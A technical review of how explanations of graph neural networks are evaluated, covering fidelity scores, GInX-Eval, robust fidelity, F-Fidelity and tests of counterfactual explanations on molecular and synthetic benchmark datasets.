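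Scores based on correct and incorrect labels have a similar problem. Suppose a network classifies three of four graphs correctly, and removing the explanations makes one of those three predictions wrong and the fourth right. If the score averages the signed changes, the two cancel out and Fid+ is 0. If it averages their absolute values, Fid+ is 0.5.

### How unfamiliar graphs distort the scores

Both scores require the network to classify graphs that may be unlike its training data, so a fidelity test has the same ambiguity as a flipped prediction. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a nitro group in Mutagenicity (their "MUTAG"), where the explanation has only two edges and an average molecule has about 31. Computing Fid− therefore means having the network classify a fragment far smaller than the molecules it normally receives.

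In one molecule, removing the nitro group lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.619 (Fid+), but keeping only the nitro group lowered it by 0.627 (Fid−). A deliberately misleading subgraph, ten edits away from the correct explanation, did better on both scores, with a Fid+ of 0.697 and a Fid− of −0.030.

Zheng and colleagues also construct a case in which a perfect explanation gets a poor score. Each graph is random, and with probability $q$ it also contains a particular ring through all its nodes. The correct label is 1 if the graph contains the ring and has at least a certain number of edges. Almost every graph in the data has enough edges. The network follows this rule exactly. For a graph with label 1, the best explanation is the ring. Removing the ring changes the prediction to 0, but so does removing everything else, because the ring alone has too few edges. The difference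 between Fid+ and Fid− is therefore 0. Giving the whole graph as the explanation explains nothing, but it produces a difference of $q$.

#### Comparing with random edges

Removing the same number of random edges roughly shows how much of a drop is specific to the explanation. Suppose that removing an explanation lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.30, a drop of 0.65, and removing as many random edges lowers it to 0.45, a drop of 0.50. About 77 per cent of the explanation's drop is not specific to it, and only the remaining 0.15 is evidence that its edges matter more than others.

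The comparison works best when the random edges seldom belong to the true explanation. Two random bonds in a 31-bond molecule include at least one bond of a particular two-bond nitro group only 13 per cent of the time. But removing five random edges from a ring-class graph in BA-2Motifs breaks the five-edge ring 71 per cent of the time. Removing them would lower the probability partly because it removes evidence the explanation also contains, so the comparison would underestimate the explanation.

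*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) compares explanations with random subgraphs in this way for networks that produce an explanation with each prediction. It also warns that the scores are unreliable when a network predicts the most common class too often. In the extreme case, a network that gives every graph the same label has a perfect label-based Fid− for any explanation, because no subgraph can change its prediction.

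### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues tested their faithfulness score on explanations whose quality they already knew. "Truth" marks the edges of the planted or chemically known motif, "Inverse" marks all the other edges, and "Random" gives every edge a random importance between 0 and 1. A useful score should rank Truth first and Inverse last.

Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with known explanations except Benzene. A confident network that gave every fragment the same label would score about 0.5 on a dataset with two equally common classes, since it would be right for half of the fragments and completely wrong for the other half. Random scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse was by far the best on MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from handwritten digits.

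Apart from any effect of unfamiliar graphs, these three baselines may have won partly because they kept more of the graph. Amara and colleagues scored them on their full masks. A random mask gives almost every edge some weight, so it can leave the whole graph in place, and Inverse keeps roughly three-quarters of the edges on MNISTbin. Truth keeps only about 22 per cent of the edges on BA-2Motifs.

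The ranking of real explanation methods also changed when Amara and colleagues switched between hard and soft deletion. The best three methods changed on every dataset except Benzene. A method could therefore appear to improve just because the test removed edges differently.

#### Fine-tuning on reduced graphs

GInX-Eval, their alternative, lets the network adapt to missing edges before measuring its accuracy:

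1. Use an explanation method to rank the edges of every graph.
2. Remove the highest-ranked share $t$ of the edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the original network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat the process for values of $t$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The GInX score is $1 - \mathrm{accuracy}$ at each value of $t$. A high score means the network can't recover the label from the remaining edges, so the removed ones must have been informative.

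A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether a method puts the most informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it occurs as the first tenth of the edges is removed, but only 0.06 if it occurs as the share removed rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

On BA-HouseGrid, fine-tuning separated the three baselines as it should. Accuracy fell sharply after 10 per cent of the edges were removed in Truth's order, began to fall after 20 per cent in random order, and didn't fall in Inverse's order. But on most datasets, random removal lowered accuracy about as much as removal in Truth's order. Amara and colleagues explain that removing a few edges of a motif can destroy its information, which fits the 71 per cent chance of breaking a ring in the example above.

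This makes random removal a hard baseline to beat. Several methods did no better than random, including Occlusion and the gradient-based Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which had often scored well on faithfulness. GNNExplainer and D4Explainer were competitive with both Random and Truth. So the GInX score can identify poor methods, but on many of these datasets it can't clearly distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

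#### Objections to fine-tuning

GInX-Eval tests a fine-tuned network, but the explanation describes the original one. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains two chemical groups, A and B, that no non-mutagenic molecule contains, and the original network responds only to A. A faithful explanation identifies A. Once GInX-Eval removes A from the training graphs, the network can learn to use B. Its accuracy recovers, and A appears uninformative even though the original prediction depended on it entirely. The test measures whether the remaining edges contain enough information to predict the label, not which edges the original network used.

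The pattern of missing edges can also reveal the label. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) discusses this "information leakage" in ROAR, an earlier test for image classifiers that retrains the network after removing the important pixels. For example, an explanation method might mark three bonds in every mutagenic molecule and none in the others. A network retrained without the marked bonds could recognise the mutagenic molecules by their missing bonds. Its accuracy would stay high, so the bonds would wrongly appear unimportant. GInX-Eval has the same weakness, because its training graphs also depend on the explanations.

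GInX-Eval also takes a lot of computation, because it has to fine-tune the network for every explanation method and every value of $t$. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend using it to check other measures and known explanations, not as a routine score.

### Robust fidelity

The score that Zheng and colleagues propose leaves the network unchanged and removes fewer edges. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that selects each edge of a subgraph independently with probability $\alpha$. The robust scores are

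$$Fid_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\big]$$

$$Fid_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S)\big)\big]$$

The first formula removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores, while $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leave every graph intact, so both scores are always zero. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the first formula removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges and the second removes about a tenth of the others. They average each score over 50 random selections.

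To test the scores, they progressively damaged the known motifs by dropping some of their edges and adding edges from the rest of the graph. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the edit distance between the damaged explanation and the true motif. An ideal Fid+ falls steadily as the explanation gets worse, giving a correlation of −1, and an ideal Fid− rises steadily, giving a correlation of 1. GCN stands for graph convolutional network.

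| Network | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | Mutagenicity | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
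| GIN | Mutagenicity | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while the original scores often had little relation to the explanations' quality. But for GIN on Tree-Grid, all the scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly in node classification, although its test accuracy on this dataset was 97 per cent. The network may instead classify nodes without relying on the grid in the way people expect. In that case, the scores could reflect the network's behaviour accurately even though they disagree with the planted motif.

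The whole experiment is limited because agreement with a motif is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the motif, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it does. In Villia and colleagues' brute-force search, many edits flipped predictions without touching the motif.

#### Choosing how much to remove

The results depend on $\alpha_1$. For the graph convolutional network on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ became positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2, so worse explanations tended to score higher. Real datasets usually lack a known motif that could be used to choose a safe value.

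A low $\alpha_1$ also makes the score depend on the explanation's size. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, a two-edge explanation stays intact in 81 per cent of the selections, so its robust Fid+ can't exceed 0.19. A five-edge explanation stays intact in 59 per cent, so its score can reach 0.41. Robust Fid+ is therefore best suited to comparing explanations of the same size. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like the original ones, favour explanations with redundant edges, and that an explanation containing the whole graph gets the best possible score.

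Removing fewer edges doesn't always produce familiar graphs either. Deleting a single edge can open a ring. In the molecule described earlier, randomly deleting about 10 per cent of the bonds outside the nitro group still lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.303. Either the network relied on some of those bonds or it was sensitive to small random deletions. The robust scores ranked the nitro group above the misleading subgraph, but by narrow margins. Robust Fid+ was 0.092 for the nitro group and 0.056 for the misleading subgraph, and robust Fid− was 0.303 and 0.352 respectively.

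The extra selections make scoring slower. With the graph convolutional network, scoring the known explanations took 49 seconds instead of 3 on BA-2Motifs, and 302 seconds instead of 57 on Mutagenicity.

### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity, from the 2024 paper of the same name, combines robust fidelity with fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their elements, such as pixels or words, removed at random. Because the removal doesn't depend on any explanation, it can't leak the label as ROAR can, and one fine-tuned copy works for all explanation methods. Comparing two methods on an image dataset took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

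During the evaluation, F-Fidelity never removes more elements than the copy learned to handle. For an input with $N$ elements and an explanation with $s$ of them, it removes the share

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

of the explanation. The default values are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. In a 30-element input, the limit is three elements. A ten-element explanation would lose five at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the formula lowers the share to 0.3. A similar limit applies to the elements outside the explanation.

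Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. They added increasing noise to an explanation and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. The rank correlation between noise and score should ideally be −1. For Grad-CAM explanations of CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.81 for ordinary Fid+, 0.20 for its robust version, 0.99 for ROAR and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. For another explanation method, both the robust version and F-Fidelity reached −1. On text, ordinary fidelity already worked well.

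The difference between images and text is consistent with how well the networks handled missing input. Removing 10 per cent of the pixels cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent, but its fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0. A text classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.5 to 79.8 per cent without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring a network's accuracy on inputs with random parts removed, and using the simpler scores if accuracy barely changes.

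F-Fidelity still tests explanations on a fine-tuned copy of the network rather than the original. Fine-tuning with a higher $\beta$ made the copy more accurate on reduced images, but its predictions agreed less often with the original's. Zheng and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable at the default $\beta$ of 0.1.

#### Applying F-Fidelity to graphs

Training with random edge removal may work less well for graph networks, since Lee and colleagues gained little from dropping edges. It can also train the model on wrong labels, as with the broken rings in Tree-Cycles. In a ring-class graph from BA-2Motifs, $\beta = 0.1$ allows the removal of two of the 25 edges, and two random deletions break the ring about 37 per cent of the time. A copy trained to classify these broken graphs as rings would keep its prediction when the evaluation removed part of the ring, so the correct explanation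 would get a low Fid+.

#### Finding the size of an explanation

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many elements matter. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for an idealised classifier and a correct ranking of the elements, the Fid+ version of the score rises as $s$ grows towards the number of most influential elements. Once $s$ is large enough, F-Fidelity removes a fixed number of elements, so a larger explanation spreads the removals over less important ones and the score falls. In images where a handwritten digit covered between 10 and 25 per cent of the area, the turning point or plateau of the curve indicated the digit's size.

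This is the size of the factual explanation, such as all five edges of a ring, and not of a minimal counterfactual.

### When the scores disagree

Fidelity scores can conflict even when the network classifies every reduced graph correctly. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups with two bonds each, and the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 1 if at least one complete group is present and 0 otherwise. The table compares three explanations of its prediction.

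| Explanation | Edges | Fid+ | Fid− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bond from each group | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both nitro groups | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One group is enough for the prediction, so it has a perfect Fid−, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because the other group remains. Deleting one bond from each group flips the prediction and is the smallest counterfactual that only deletes edges. These two bonds have a perfect Fid+ and the worst possible Fid−. Only the four-edge explanation does well on both scores, so combining them favors a larger explanation than the minimal counterfactual.

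*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, explanations that give a minimal subgraph sufficient for the label have a faithfulness of exactly zero. Faithfulness here is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which are measured by making random changes outside and inside the explanation, respectively. The mean is zero if either is zero. In the example, a single nitro group is sufficient but not necessary, so the score would be zero if the changes always broke the group. An explanation that lists all possible causes of the prediction scores better but is longer. The result also depends on which random changes the researcher allows.

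Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the text-classification counterparts of Fid+ and Fid− can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute such conflicts to three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. Robust fidelity, for instance, uses different altered inputs from ordinary fidelity and averages over many of them, but scores the model's response in the same way.

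Shanklin and colleagues think the right choices depend on what the explanation claims and why someone needs it. If it claims that deleting two bonds would change the prediction, the test should delete those bonds, but if it claims that a nitro group was enough for the prediction, the test should keep the group. Failing the other test doesn't make either claim false. The researchers don't cover counterfactual explanations but suggest that a similar analysis may apply to them.

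#### Recent practice

The original scores are still used despite these criticisms. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses the plain difference between Fid+ and Fid− as its main measure, averaged over explanations of several sizes. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary size, but it doesn't make the reduced graphs more similar to the training graphs. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) reports fidelity but warns that some explanations consist of several disconnected pieces, which a network trained on connected graphs may classify badly.

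*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on agreement with human annotations rather than on fidelity. Its method removes unnecessary edges from explanations, but removing them sometimes worsened Fid−. Lightly adapting the classifier reduced the problem, so the paper attributes it to graphs that are unfamiliar to the classifier rather than to the explanations. Measuring agreement with annotations avoids these unfamiliar graphs, but it doesn't test what the network used.

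Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace fidelity with a test of whether explanations help train better networks. They train a new network while discouraging it from responding to nodes outside the explanations, then test it on graphs that differ systematically from the training data, such as heavier molecules. Their score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without explanations. If accuracy rises from 60 to 66 per cent, the score is 10 per cent.

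The reasoning is that true causes of a label should remain useful when the data change, whereas accidental associations may not. But this rewards explanations for identifying the chemical causes of a label rather than what the original network relied on. If that network relied on an accidental association, a faithful explanation would lead the new network to make the same mistake and would get a low score.

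## Testing whether a flipped prediction holds up

Fidelity scores test a factual explanation by removing edges. A counterfactual has already changed both the graph and the prediction, so it needs a test of whether the flip would mislead someone who relied on it. Bechtoldt and Bender test finished counterfactuals by checking whether a separately trained classifier's prediction also flips, whether chemistry software accepts the altered molecule, and how much of the original graph is intact.

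### A second classifier

The idea of using a second classifier comes from work on images. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) used distillation to train a new network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the predictions of the network being explained. If an edit flips the original network's prediction only because of that network's particular weights, the new network's prediction should stay the same. If the edit changes something that both networks have learned to use, both predictions should flip.

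A flip counts as confirmed when the second classifier also gives the edited graph the target label. Bechtoldt and Bender report two rates. The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the confirmed share of the flips, and the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) is the share of all inputs that end in a confirmed flip:

$$NA = \frac{N_{confirmed}}{N_{flipped}}, \qquad NAFR = \frac{N_{confirmed}}{N} = \text{flip rate} \times NA$$

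The Mutagenicity test used five samples of 100 molecules. XPlore flipped 461 of the 500 predictions, but the second classifier confirmed only 293 of those flips, giving XPlore an NA of 63.5 per cent and an NAFR of 58.6 per cent. CF² flipped 311 and had 255 confirmed, for an NA of 82.0 per cent and an NAFR of 51.0 per cent. Counting only confirmed flips reduces XPlore's lead over CF² from 150 molecules to 38.

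NA can make a method that rarely succeeds look good. D4Explainer has the highest NA on Mutagenicity, 95.7 per cent, but it flipped only 69 predictions. GDCE-I, the diffusion method from the same paper, has a slightly lower NA, 91.3 per cent, but flipped 485.

The formula for NAFR uses only the edited graph. If the two classifiers already disagreed about the original molecule, the second one may have given it the target label from the start, and the flip counts as confirmed even if the edit had no effect on the second classifier. A good counterfactual can also go unconfirmed, because the classifiers may disagree about ordinary graphs. If they agree on 90 per cent of ordinary graphs, NA would be only about 90 per cent even if every counterfactual were an ordinary graph of the target class. In that case, GDCE-I's 91.3 per cent might be as good as a method can get, while XPlore's 63.5 per cent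 would still be low.

Researchers also have to decide what to count when a method makes several attempts at one input. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which uses NAFR for images, counts each input once and takes the attempt that most convinced the original classifier. (The formula printed there leaves out the second classifier, although the text describes it.)

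### Six methods and one classifier

Bechtoldt and Bender ran six methods against the same graph convolutional network on each of four datasets. Some methods search with fractional edges, or with atoms that are partly carbon and partly nitrogen. Before scoring, they rounded every counterfactual to a proper graph, with each edge present or absent and each atom a single element, and required the prediction to stay flipped after rounding.

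To measure how much of the graph is intact, they use separate scores for edges, node types and bond types. The edge score is

$$\text{edge sparsity} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edges added} + \text{edges deleted}}{\text{original edges}},\ 0\right)$$

Deleting three bonds from a 31-bond molecule and adding two gives $1 - 5/31 = 0.84$. In the table of Mutagenicity results, the "confirmed and valid" column gives the share of all inputs for which the flip was confirmed and the chemistry program RDKit accepted the molecule.

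| Method | Flip rate | NA | NAFR | Confirmed and valid | Edge sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 82.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 0.396 |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 81.1% | 55.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 63.5% | 58.6% | 5.0% | 0.613 |
| UCExplainer | 15.8% | 93.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 1.000 |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 95.7% | 13.2% | 12.0% | 0.597 |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 74.4% | 0.657 |

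UCExplainer's perfect edge score is misleading because, in this benchmark, it left every edge alone and changed the features instead. *Unified counterfactual explainer for graph neural networks* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2026) describes its counterfactuals as realistic and says that it jointly optimises changes to edges, edge attributes and node features. Here, the altered atoms belonged partly to several elements at once, which the classifier had never seen. The 15.8 per cent in the table are the flips that remained after rounding, and about a quarter of the atoms had changed element.

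The next table gives the flip rate and then NAFR for the other datasets.

| Method | Benzene | PROTEINS | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 56.6%, 55.0% | 75.9%, 73.0% | 19.4%, 13.0% |
| C2Explainer | 66.6%, 61.0% | 43.1%, 37.4% | 5.4%, 3.6% |
| XPlore | 67.0%, 59.8% | 80.5%, 64.9% | 14.2%, 8.2% |
| UCExplainer | 20.2%, 18.4% | 24.1%, 22.4% | 53.2%, 47.4% |
| D4Explainer | 29.0%, 29.0% | 13.2%, 12.1% | 0%, 0% |
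| GDCE-I | 88.8%, 85.8% | 85.1%, 74.7% | 99.6%, 95.4% |

GDCE-I has the highest NAFR on every dataset, but its lead over CF² on PROTEINS is only three of the 174 test graphs. The PROTEINS classifier is also poor, labelling 63 per cent of the test graphs correctly when always choosing the more common class would get about 53 per cent right. On Twitter, GDCE-I keeps 96 per cent of the edges but replaces about half of the words. A second classifier will probably agree that replacing so many words changes a sentence's sentiment, so a high NAFR is weak evidence that the explanation is concise.

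GDCE-I may also have a built-in advantage in this test, because its generator and the second classifier both learn from the original classifier's predictions. XPlore instead follows the original classifier's gradients, so it can more easily find a weakness that only that classifier has.

Smaller edits were somewhat less likely to be confirmed. When Bechtoldt and Bender made GDCE-I's edits smaller by raising the guidance scale from 1 to 5, NA fell from 94.4 to 89.6 per cent. NAFR still rose, from 69.9 to 89.4 per cent, because stronger guidance produced many more flips.

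### What the chemistry check accepts

The validity column measures different things in different experiments. Bechtoldt and Bender first define it as the fraction of counterfactuals that RDKit accepts, but in their conclusion they describe the same numbers as counterfactuals that are both non-adversarial and valid. On Mutagenicity, CF² has 51.0 per cent confirmed flips and 50.8 per cent validity, so 254 of its 255 confirmed flips are valid. In their other experiments, the column counts every valid flip, confirmed or not, which is why the same GDCE-I run scores 74.4 per cent in one place and 81.6 in another.

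Nearly all of CF²'s confirmed flips pass, compared with 84 per cent of GDCE-I's. CF²'s result is surprisingly good because the method deletes about 60 per cent of the edges. An average molecule of 30 atoms is left with about 12 bonds, so it breaks into at least 18 disconnected pieces.

The check accepts such debris because deleting bonds can't cause the error that RDKit raises when an atom has more bonds than its element allows. The molecule also doesn't have to be in one piece. The check uses SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, and Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* explains that a dot separates parts with no bond between them.

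*GNNX-BENCH* applied a stricter test to its own CF² counterfactuals for Mutagenicity, checking how many were connected graphs. If they had been connected as often as the original molecules, about 207 would have passed, but none did. For RCExplainer, which also deletes edges, the expected number was 233 and the actual number was 70.

On Benzene, CF² scores zero for validity, although 97 per cent of its flips are confirmed. This is partly because of how the bonds are labelled. CF² keeps the original label of every bond it doesn't delete, so when it opens a benzene ring, the remaining bonds are still marked as aromatic. RDKit raises an error when it finds an aromatic bond outside a ring. In *Delete atoms can leave dangling aromaticity* (2022), a thread on the RDKit mailing list, a user has the same problem after removing atoms from a ring. The suggested solution is to rewrite the ring with alternating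 single and double bonds before cutting it.

With that extra step, many of CF²'s broken rings might have passed. Mutagenicity probably already stores its rings in the alternating form, which would explain why CF² scores 50.8 per cent on that dataset and zero on the other. Neither score measures well whether a chemist would recognise the result as a version of the original molecule.

C2Explainer, XPlore and D4Explainer add edges without choosing a bond type, so Bechtoldt and Bender count every added edge as a single bond. Single bonds are the least likely to exceed an atom's valence, and they are also the most common type in both datasets, at 81 per cent of the bonds in Mutagenicity and 56 per cent in Benzene. Even so, only 25 of XPlore's 293 confirmed flips on Mutagenicity were valid, and only one of C2Explainer's 279. If hydrogen atoms are nodes in the graph, most atoms already have all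 the bonds they can form, so adding a bond exceeds their valence unless another edit removes one.

GDCE-I chooses bond types, but more than half of its confirmed flips on Benzene still failed the chemistry check. It found a confirmed counterfactual for 85.8 per cent of inputs, and one that was also valid for only 36.0 per cent. The dataset explains only a small part of this gap. It cuts molecules off at 25 atoms, which leaves some rings incomplete, but 89 per cent of the original molecules pass the check.

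### Changing the classifier under test

A method's flip rate can depend heavily on the network it explains. Bechtoldt and Bender ran each method on Mutagenicity, first with the classifier from its own paper and then with their shared classifier, keeping everything else the same. C2Explainer's flip rate fell from 98.4 to 68.8 per cent and CF²'s from 82.0 to 62.2, while D4Explainer's roughly halved. UCExplainer's flip rate rose, and GDCE-I's rose from 90.8 to 97.0.

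C2Explainer also made far more edge edits with the shared classifier than with its own. The number rose from 8.4 per cent of the original number of edges, or two or three edits in an average molecule, to 139 per cent, or about 43 edits. The edge score understates this increase because it can't fall below zero. For CF², the share of edited edges stayed at 60 per cent, so changing the classifier doesn't always affect the size of the explanations.

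GDCE-I seems stable in this comparison, but it did worse with a network that receives bond types than with one that doesn't. On Mutagenicity, its flip rate fell from 97.0 to 77.0 per cent, and its NAFR from 88.6 to 62.8. Both networks are about 81 per cent accurate on the test molecules, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

### Artefact or behaviour

Researchers disagree about what an unconfirmed flip means. Bender and colleagues treat one as adversarial, because the search may have found a small local irregularity in the classifier that doesn't reflect its general behavior. They argue that keeping the search close to real data doesn't solve this, since such irregularities also occur among realistic inputs. Bechtoldt and Bender take the same view for graphs and want graphs close to a counterfactual to have the new label too.

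The opposing argument is that a counterfactual describes one particular model, even if a network with different starting weights would behave differently. A company that screens molecules with the model would want to know if a strange edit makes the model classify a molecule as harmless. Altmeyer and colleagues note that any counterfactual that flips the prediction agrees perfectly with the model's output, however odd it looks. Their objection to relying on a separate generator applies equally to a second classifier.

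A counterfactual that flips a prediction may not be faithful to the classifier. In one example, three methods change an image of a 9 so that a classifier classifies it as a 7. One result is almost indistinguishable from the original, another looks like an adversarial example, and the third looks like a plausible 7. The classifier is highly confident about all three, so we can't tell from its output which one best explains its behavior.

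To measure faithfulness, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust each one to raise the classifier's score for the target class, with some noise added at every step. This produces a set of examples that are typical of the class as the classifier represents it. A counterfactual is unfaithful to the extent that it is far from them on average:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{dist}(x', \hat{x}_i)$$

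where $\hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_n$ are the generated examples. This could reject an isolated quirk without consulting another network. The procedure follows gradients, though, so using it on graphs would require some way to handle edges that are either present or absent.

The second-classifier test can also reject a real reason. Suppose the original network learned that a rare sulphur group indicates mutagenicity, but the second classifier was trained on too few examples to learn this. Removing the group then flips only the original network's prediction. The test would count the flip as adversarial, although the group was the reason for the prediction.

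A second classifier can also confirm a mistake, as some of Bechtoldt and Bender's results for Benzene show. The network that receives bond types classified every test molecule correctly. GDCE-I flipped 474 of its 500 predictions, and at least 143 of the counterfactuals were valid molecules. Of the valid ones, 86.4 per cent had gained or lost a benzene ring as the new label required, but the other 13.6 per cent, or at least 19 molecules, had not. The second classifier failed to confirm only five flips, so it must have confirmed at least 14 of these errors. In all of them, the network wrongly predicted that the molecule had gained a ring.

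If a separately trained copy of the network makes the same flip, that is evidence that the behaviour is systematic. It doesn't establish that the new label is right or that the graph is realistic. Training several copies instead of one would show how consistent the flip is, distinguishing a flip that nine out of ten copies share from one that only the original network makes.

The image experiments suggest that systematic flips are also more useful for repairing a model. Bender and colleagues simulated a user who looks at counterfactuals, identifies irrelevant features and proposes additional training data. They then retrained the classifier and measured the share of its errors that disappeared:

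$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Gain is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, so going from 80 to 90 per cent is a gain of 50 per cent. In one dataset, the developers of a method called SCE added a copyright tag to photographs so that it tended to occur with smiling faces. Another method, DiME, flipped 88.5 per cent of the predictions, but only 12.4 per cent of its flips were confirmed, and the gain was 3 per cent. SCE flipped 94 per cent, all of its flips were confirmed, and the gain was 69.6 per cent.

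SCE searches with the gradients of a distilled copy, so it was likely to do well with a distilled judge. The gain is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that judge. In another experiment, removing the generative model from SCE reduced the confirmed share from 96 to 41 per cent and the gain from 93 to 33 per cent. But the flip rate also halved, so the simulated user had fewer counterfactuals to learn from.

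A distilled copy can confirm a fault like reliance on the copyright tag because it is trained to imitate predictions that already depend on the tag. Someone debugging a model can use the test to sort faults by likely cause. A wrong flip that the test confirms suggests a problem with the training data or the type of network, while an unconfirmed one may disappear after retraining with a new random seed, although retraining may also introduce others.

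### Explaining a decision, finding faults and giving advice

An edit that works well as an attack may be a poor explanation. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that HotFlip, an attack that changes as little text as possible, tends to do well on flip rate and sparsity, while attacks in general do poorly on plausibility. A benchmark that measured only flips and edit counts could therefore rank an attack above a good explanation.

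To explain why a model classified a molecule as mutagenic, a counterfactual should make a small set of edits, each necessary for the flip, that produce a graph the model can be expected to handle normally. Deleting a citation in a citation graph may be fine, but opening a benzene ring is less informative than replacing one of its atoms, because the replacement leaves a recognisable molecule. If another network's prediction also flips, the same reason is more likely to apply to similar molecules.

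A tester looking for faults should allow a much wider range of edits, including additions, deletions and changes of atom type that a chemist would never make. Edits outside the motif are especially useful when the true label is known to depend only on the motif, because any flip they cause is an error. Searching for the smallest edit helps here, since it tends to find where the model is most fragile. Impossible inputs matter less if the system rejects them before they reach the model, but a tester can still submit an atom that is partly two elements to see whether that check is missing.

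*GNNX-BENCH* argues that recourse, meaning changes that would get someone a better outcome, has to be something the person can do, and it requires the edited graph to follow the rules of its domain. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't act on advice to befriend a billionaire, and a chemist can't make a compound that exists only as 18 fragments. The edit may need to be larger than the minimum so that the person can carry it out, or so that the new prediction holds by more than a tiny margin.

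Confirming a flip is particularly important for advice because the model may change before the person acts. If a lender retrains its network while an applicant is building new connections, a flip that depended on the old weights may no longer work. A distilled copy only roughly approximates the lender's next model, which would learn from new data as well as start from new weights. For the chemist, even a flip that appears in every copy is still a prediction, and only a laboratory test can show whether the compound still causes mutations.
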